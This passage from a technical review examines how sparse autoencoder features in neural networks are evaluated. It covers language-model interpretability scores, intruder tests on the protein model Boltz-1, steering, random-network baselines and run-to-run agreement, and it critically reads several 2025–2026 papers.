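*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) divides this rise in loss by the rise from replacing x with zeros. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.4 normally, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 10.4 with zeros. The ratio is 0.3/8, or just under 4%, even though a loss difference of 0.31 separated a 410-million-parameter model from a 160-million-parameter one in the experiments of Tamkin and colleagues. The ratio is small mainly because deleting a whole layer's output raises the loss so much, so the raw rise is more informative.

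Adding the error x − x̂ back to the reconstruction restores the original predictions exactly. But the error then acts as a residual pathway, and as in the concept models, nobody knows what that pathway contains. The error can also be sizable. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, a JumpReLU autoencoder with 160 active features explained 85% of the variance, leaving 15% in the error.

### Scoring features with a language model

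Nobody can read 73,728 features by hand, so researchers usually give the job to a language model. SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, includes an automated interpretability score of this kind. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues use, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that activate a feature strongly and writes a short description. A separate copy of the model reads only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions,

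(1/M) Σ_m 1[ŷ_m = y_m],

where M is the number of passages, y_m is 1 if passage m activates the feature, and ŷ_m is the prediction.

Suppose the description is "space travel". If the model correctly classifies 42 of the 50 active passages and 48 of the 50 inactive ones, the score is 90/100 = 0.90. Guessing would score about 0.50.

The description is a worse substitute for the feature than a score of 0.90 suggests, because half of the test passages are active, whereas most features are rare in ordinary text. If this feature is active in 1% of passages, 10,000 passages include 100 active ones, and the description fits 84 of them. It also fits 4% of the other 9,900, or 396. Only 84 of the 480 passages that fit the description, or 17.5%, therefore activate the feature. Random inactive passages also rarely contain near misses, the same problem as with the "search" feature in the study by Quirke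 and colleagues.

The test has several variants. In simulation, the language model predicts the feature's strength at each token, and the score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the true strengths. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens, and the language model predicts whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. Heap and colleagues mostly use fuzzing because it takes much less compute than simulation and its scores correlate with simulation scores.

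The score can detect large differences. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose neurons are sparse from the start of training, so it needs no autoencoder. A hundred of its neurons scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.61 for a dense network with the same prediction loss and 0.67 for a dense network of the same width.

### Intruder tests on features

A low automated score can mean that the feature is unreadable or that the language model described it badly. An intruder test avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't use a description. A judge has to find the example that doesn't belong, as in the word-intrusion test for topics.

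In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied the test to Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. Each amino acid in a protein's chain is called a residue. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw five stretches of 33 residues, with some residues highlighted. The feature was strongly active in four of them, and the fifth was the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers counted a feature as interpretable if the judge was right at least 50% of the time.

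Of the 141 features they tested, 17 (12%) passed. The judge's accuracy over all trials was 34%. The researchers had chosen features that are active relatively rarely. They had earlier compared features that are active much more often, and they report, without giving figures, that almost none of those were clearly interpretable. The pass rate therefore probably overstates how many of the autoencoder's features are interpretable by this test. The very common features in binary autoencoders had a similar problem.

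The judge also seems to have used little more than the identity of the highlighted amino acids. A simple rule that compared only their composition was right 36% of the time, slightly more often than the judge, and 16 of the 17 passing features also passed when the rule replaced the judge. In the 150 trials where the intruder had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the other four stretches, the judge was right only 15% of the time, no better than guessing. A feature that detects one amino acid is interpretable, but the test gives little evidence that the judge can recognise a feature for a protein's structure or function. The prompt may have contributed to the judge's reliance on amino acid identity, since it included an instruction to start from it.

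On features known to detect single amino acids, the judge was right 17% of the time with a limit of 16 tokens per answer and 97% with a limit of 512. The highlights could have given the answer away. A feature's real highlights surround the middle of the stretch, so if the researchers had highlighted the intruder at random, a program could have found it in 80% of trials by checking whether the middle residue was highlighted. They instead copied a real pattern of highlights onto the intruder, which reduced the success rate of a program given only the highlights to 20%.

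### Readability and steering

If a feature's name is accurate, strengthening the feature should push a model's text towards the named concept. Wang and colleagues tested whether autoencoders with more readable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 active features per token to about 820. To steer, a program adds the feature's direction v to the network's vector:

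x_steered = x + α m v.

Here m sets the scale, for instance the feature's largest activation, and α is a multiplier. A language model gives the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. For each autoencoder, the researchers tested 100 features, chose the multiplier using five instructions, and measured the score on another five.

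Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings of autoencoders was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This correlation is the share of pairs that the rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and close to zero or negative among the two densest groups, but each group had only 15 autoencoders.

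The link may be weak partly because many features barely affect the output. The researchers therefore amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and steered with the features that had the largest effect. The table shows steering scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
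| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Earlier selection method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Largest change in next-token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection clearly helps, but even the best score is low. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5% over the earlier method, but the figures in the table give about 30%. Some of the gain may also come from trying several groups of features for each autoencoder and keeping the one that steered best.

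Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection, because the rank correlation falls to −0.07. But this correlation is between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from selection, not the score itself. If selection raised one autoencoder's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, the second would be better for steering both before and after, but its gain would be 100% and the first one's would be 200%. More interpretable autoencoders could therefore still be better for steering after selection, even though interpretability doesn't predict how much selection helps.

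### Comparisons with random networks and random features

A feature can be readable because of patterns in the text, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of them with random weights. As a control, they gave the trained models a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

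On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained network, while the control scored close to chance. The random copies could score well because even a random network computes similar vectors for repeated uses of the same word, so a feature can be active on "orbit" and get an accurate description. But the features differed in a way the score didn't measure. Those of the random copies were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained network, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts.

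The result depends on the network. The random copies did relatively worse on the smaller Pythia models. Earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of networks trained on chess games also found clear differences between trained and random weights.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version had random decoder directions that never changed during training, and another had fixed random encoder weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The researchers tried these on four tests from earlier work:

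- Reconstruction, measured by the share of variance explained.
- The automated interpretability score.
- Sparse probing, which finds the feature that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on that feature alone.
- Causal editing, which replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now puts Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

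The restricted versions nearly match ordinary autoencoders in the paper's summary figures, with 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The researchers suspect that size alone helps on probing, because a few features out of tens of thousands will fit almost any concept by chance.

Most of the closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, whose features are not entirely random. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was unrelated to it at the start, and the encoder is unconstrained. The stricter versions did worse. With a fixed decoder, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance and had an editing score of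 about 0.6. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The tests can therefore detect a badly restricted autoencoder, but a score near 0.9 doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

The same paper tests this on artificial data, where the true directions are known. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 directions. Each direction had a binary switch and a strength. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k autoencoder recovered only 43% of the directions. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average reconstruction error, so minimizing that error does little to recover them. When all directions were equally common, the top-k design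 recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

These results depend on the setup. When Choi and colleagues made all directions equally common in their artificial data, the top-k design did well with 3,072 directions but recovered almost nothing with 12,288. Nobody knows which artificial data set is most like a real network.

### Agreement between training runs

When the directions are not known in advance, researchers can train an autoencoder several times and compare the features it learns. A 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, cited by Choi and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn substantially different features. If a "horror" feature appears in one run but not the next, it may be an artifact of that run rather than a concept the network uses.

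Choi's team compared six designs on two image networks and two small language models. They matched features one to one between runs, then measured the average cosine similarity of the features' directions and the average correlation of their strengths. The reported improvements imply that the six designs averaged about 0.71 for cosine similarity and 0.57 for correlation.

Their alternative removes the encoder and finds the best code for each vector by optimisation, both during training and afterwards. It then re-estimates the strengths of the active features without the sparsity penalty, which would change the 1.95 in the horror example back to 2. The decoder's loss also penalises features that are active together and have nearly the same direction. The method reached 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for strengths.

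Agreement between runs can be misleading by itself, though. Without the penalty on similar features, agreement on the directions for one image network rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were near-copies of others. An autoencoder with the same fixed random decoder in every run would have perfect agreement without learning any directions. On artificial data, designs with more agreement recovered more of the true directions (a correlation of 0.90), so the measure is useful when a method can't inflate agreement in ways like these.

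The method also splits broad features into narrower ones. A ReLU autoencoder had one feature for beer bottles, while the new method had separate features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The new method did about as well as the other designs on sparse probing, so the extra agreement didn't make single features better at detecting labelled concepts. Optimising every code makes training slower, and the researchers haven't tested the method on networks with billions of parameters.

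Keeping only the features that reappear can discard meaningful ones, as results from Boltz-1 show. Jedryszek and Crook found that 9 of the 17 most stable features passed the intruder test, compared with 8 of the other 124, so testing only the stable ones would have saved most of the effort. But the stable features mainly detected a single amino acid. Four features for zinc-binding sites and one for a particular site in kinase enzymes fell below the stability cut-off, even though a protein database supported their descriptions. A simpler filter kept most of these and needed only one autoencoder. It selected the 25 features that were mostly active on a single amino acid, and 14 of them passed the intruder test.

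### Does extreme sparsity destroy interpretability?

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) claim that interpretability collapses when very few features are active. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features to a variational autoencoder for images and gradually reduced the number of active features from 500 to 50. They used dSprites and Shapes3D, a similar set of colour images with six known factors. At the end, 34% of the features were dead on dSprites and 63% on Shapes3D, meaning active on fewer than one image in a thousand. With an ℓ1 penalty instead of top-k, the figures were 42% and 91%.

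The experiment doesn't support a claim about interpretability in general. The researchers counted dead features and "specialised" ones, which had more than 0.5 mutual information with a known factor, but no person or language model looked at any feature. Dead features waste space but don't make the others harder to interpret. Even with 34% dead, the dSprites autoencoder had about 5,400 live features for five factors.

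The measure of specialisation also penalises sparsity. If a feature is on for 1% of images, its on-or-off state can carry at most 0.08 bits of information about anything. To carry half a bit that way, a feature has to be on for at least 11% of images. A feature that perfectly detects a small heart in the top left corner would therefore not count as specialised. The mutual information gap stayed stable throughout, which the paper calls a paradox, but it measures the ten dense dimensions of the variational autoencoder, not the sparse features.

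Some of the paper's numbers conflict. One table lists 1,188 specialised features on dSprites with 50 active, but another lists 328 with 50 active and 1,188 with 500. The paper also describes the top-k version as 90% sparse, but 50 active features out of 8,192 would be 99.4%. With further training at the final sparsity, the number of specialised features fell by about half on dSprites but rose by 82% on Shapes3D, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent collapse.

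The variational autoencoder also kept training alongside the sparse one, so the results may not apply to a frozen network. Fifty active features is also not extreme for a sparse autoencoder. Heap and colleagues used 32, and Wang and colleagues found the strongest link between interpretability and steering at about 50. The experiment does show that reducing the number of active features can leave much of the dictionary unused while the reconstruction error stays the same.

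### Known and unknown concepts

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the entries in the network's original vector. Sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than such supervised methods, according to Jedryszek and Crook, who cite a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues. For steering, AxBench, the 2025 benchmark whose scoring Wang's team borrowed, reports in its subtitle that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". We might expect this, because a probe can use everything in the vector and is trained on the concept itself, while an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the vector, loses some information, and may have no feature that matches the concept.

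*Position* (2025) accepts that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argues that they are still powerful tools for finding unknown ones, because they produce candidate concepts, while a probe has to be given one. An auditor could use them to look for unexpected concepts that bias a model's decisions, and a medical researcher could look for concepts that predict patients' health.

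This answers the probing and steering comparisons well, but not the other criticisms. Random networks can produce readable features, training may miss rare features, and features can change from run to run. These problems matter more in a search for unknown concepts, because there are no labels to check those concepts against. Researchers therefore need to test each candidate concept on evidence that wasn't used to find it.

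In the Boltz-1 study, for example, a language model described each feature that had passed the intruder test, and the researchers turned the descriptions into predictions about a database of protein annotations. All 17 descriptions named the right amino acid, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its context were confirmed. The kinase feature, which detects histidine, was active on 9 of the 23 known sites of its kind. A histidine that activated the feature was 114 times as likely to be at such a site as the average histidine. Excluding the proteins that the language model had seen when it wrote the descriptions didn't change any of the verdicts.

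The autoencoder identified these sites without labels, and because biologists already knew them well, the result is easier to verify than a new finding. Jedryszek and Crook also point out that a match with the database doesn't show that Boltz-1 uses the feature to predict a protein's structure. Testing this would require changing the feature and observing the effect on the prediction.
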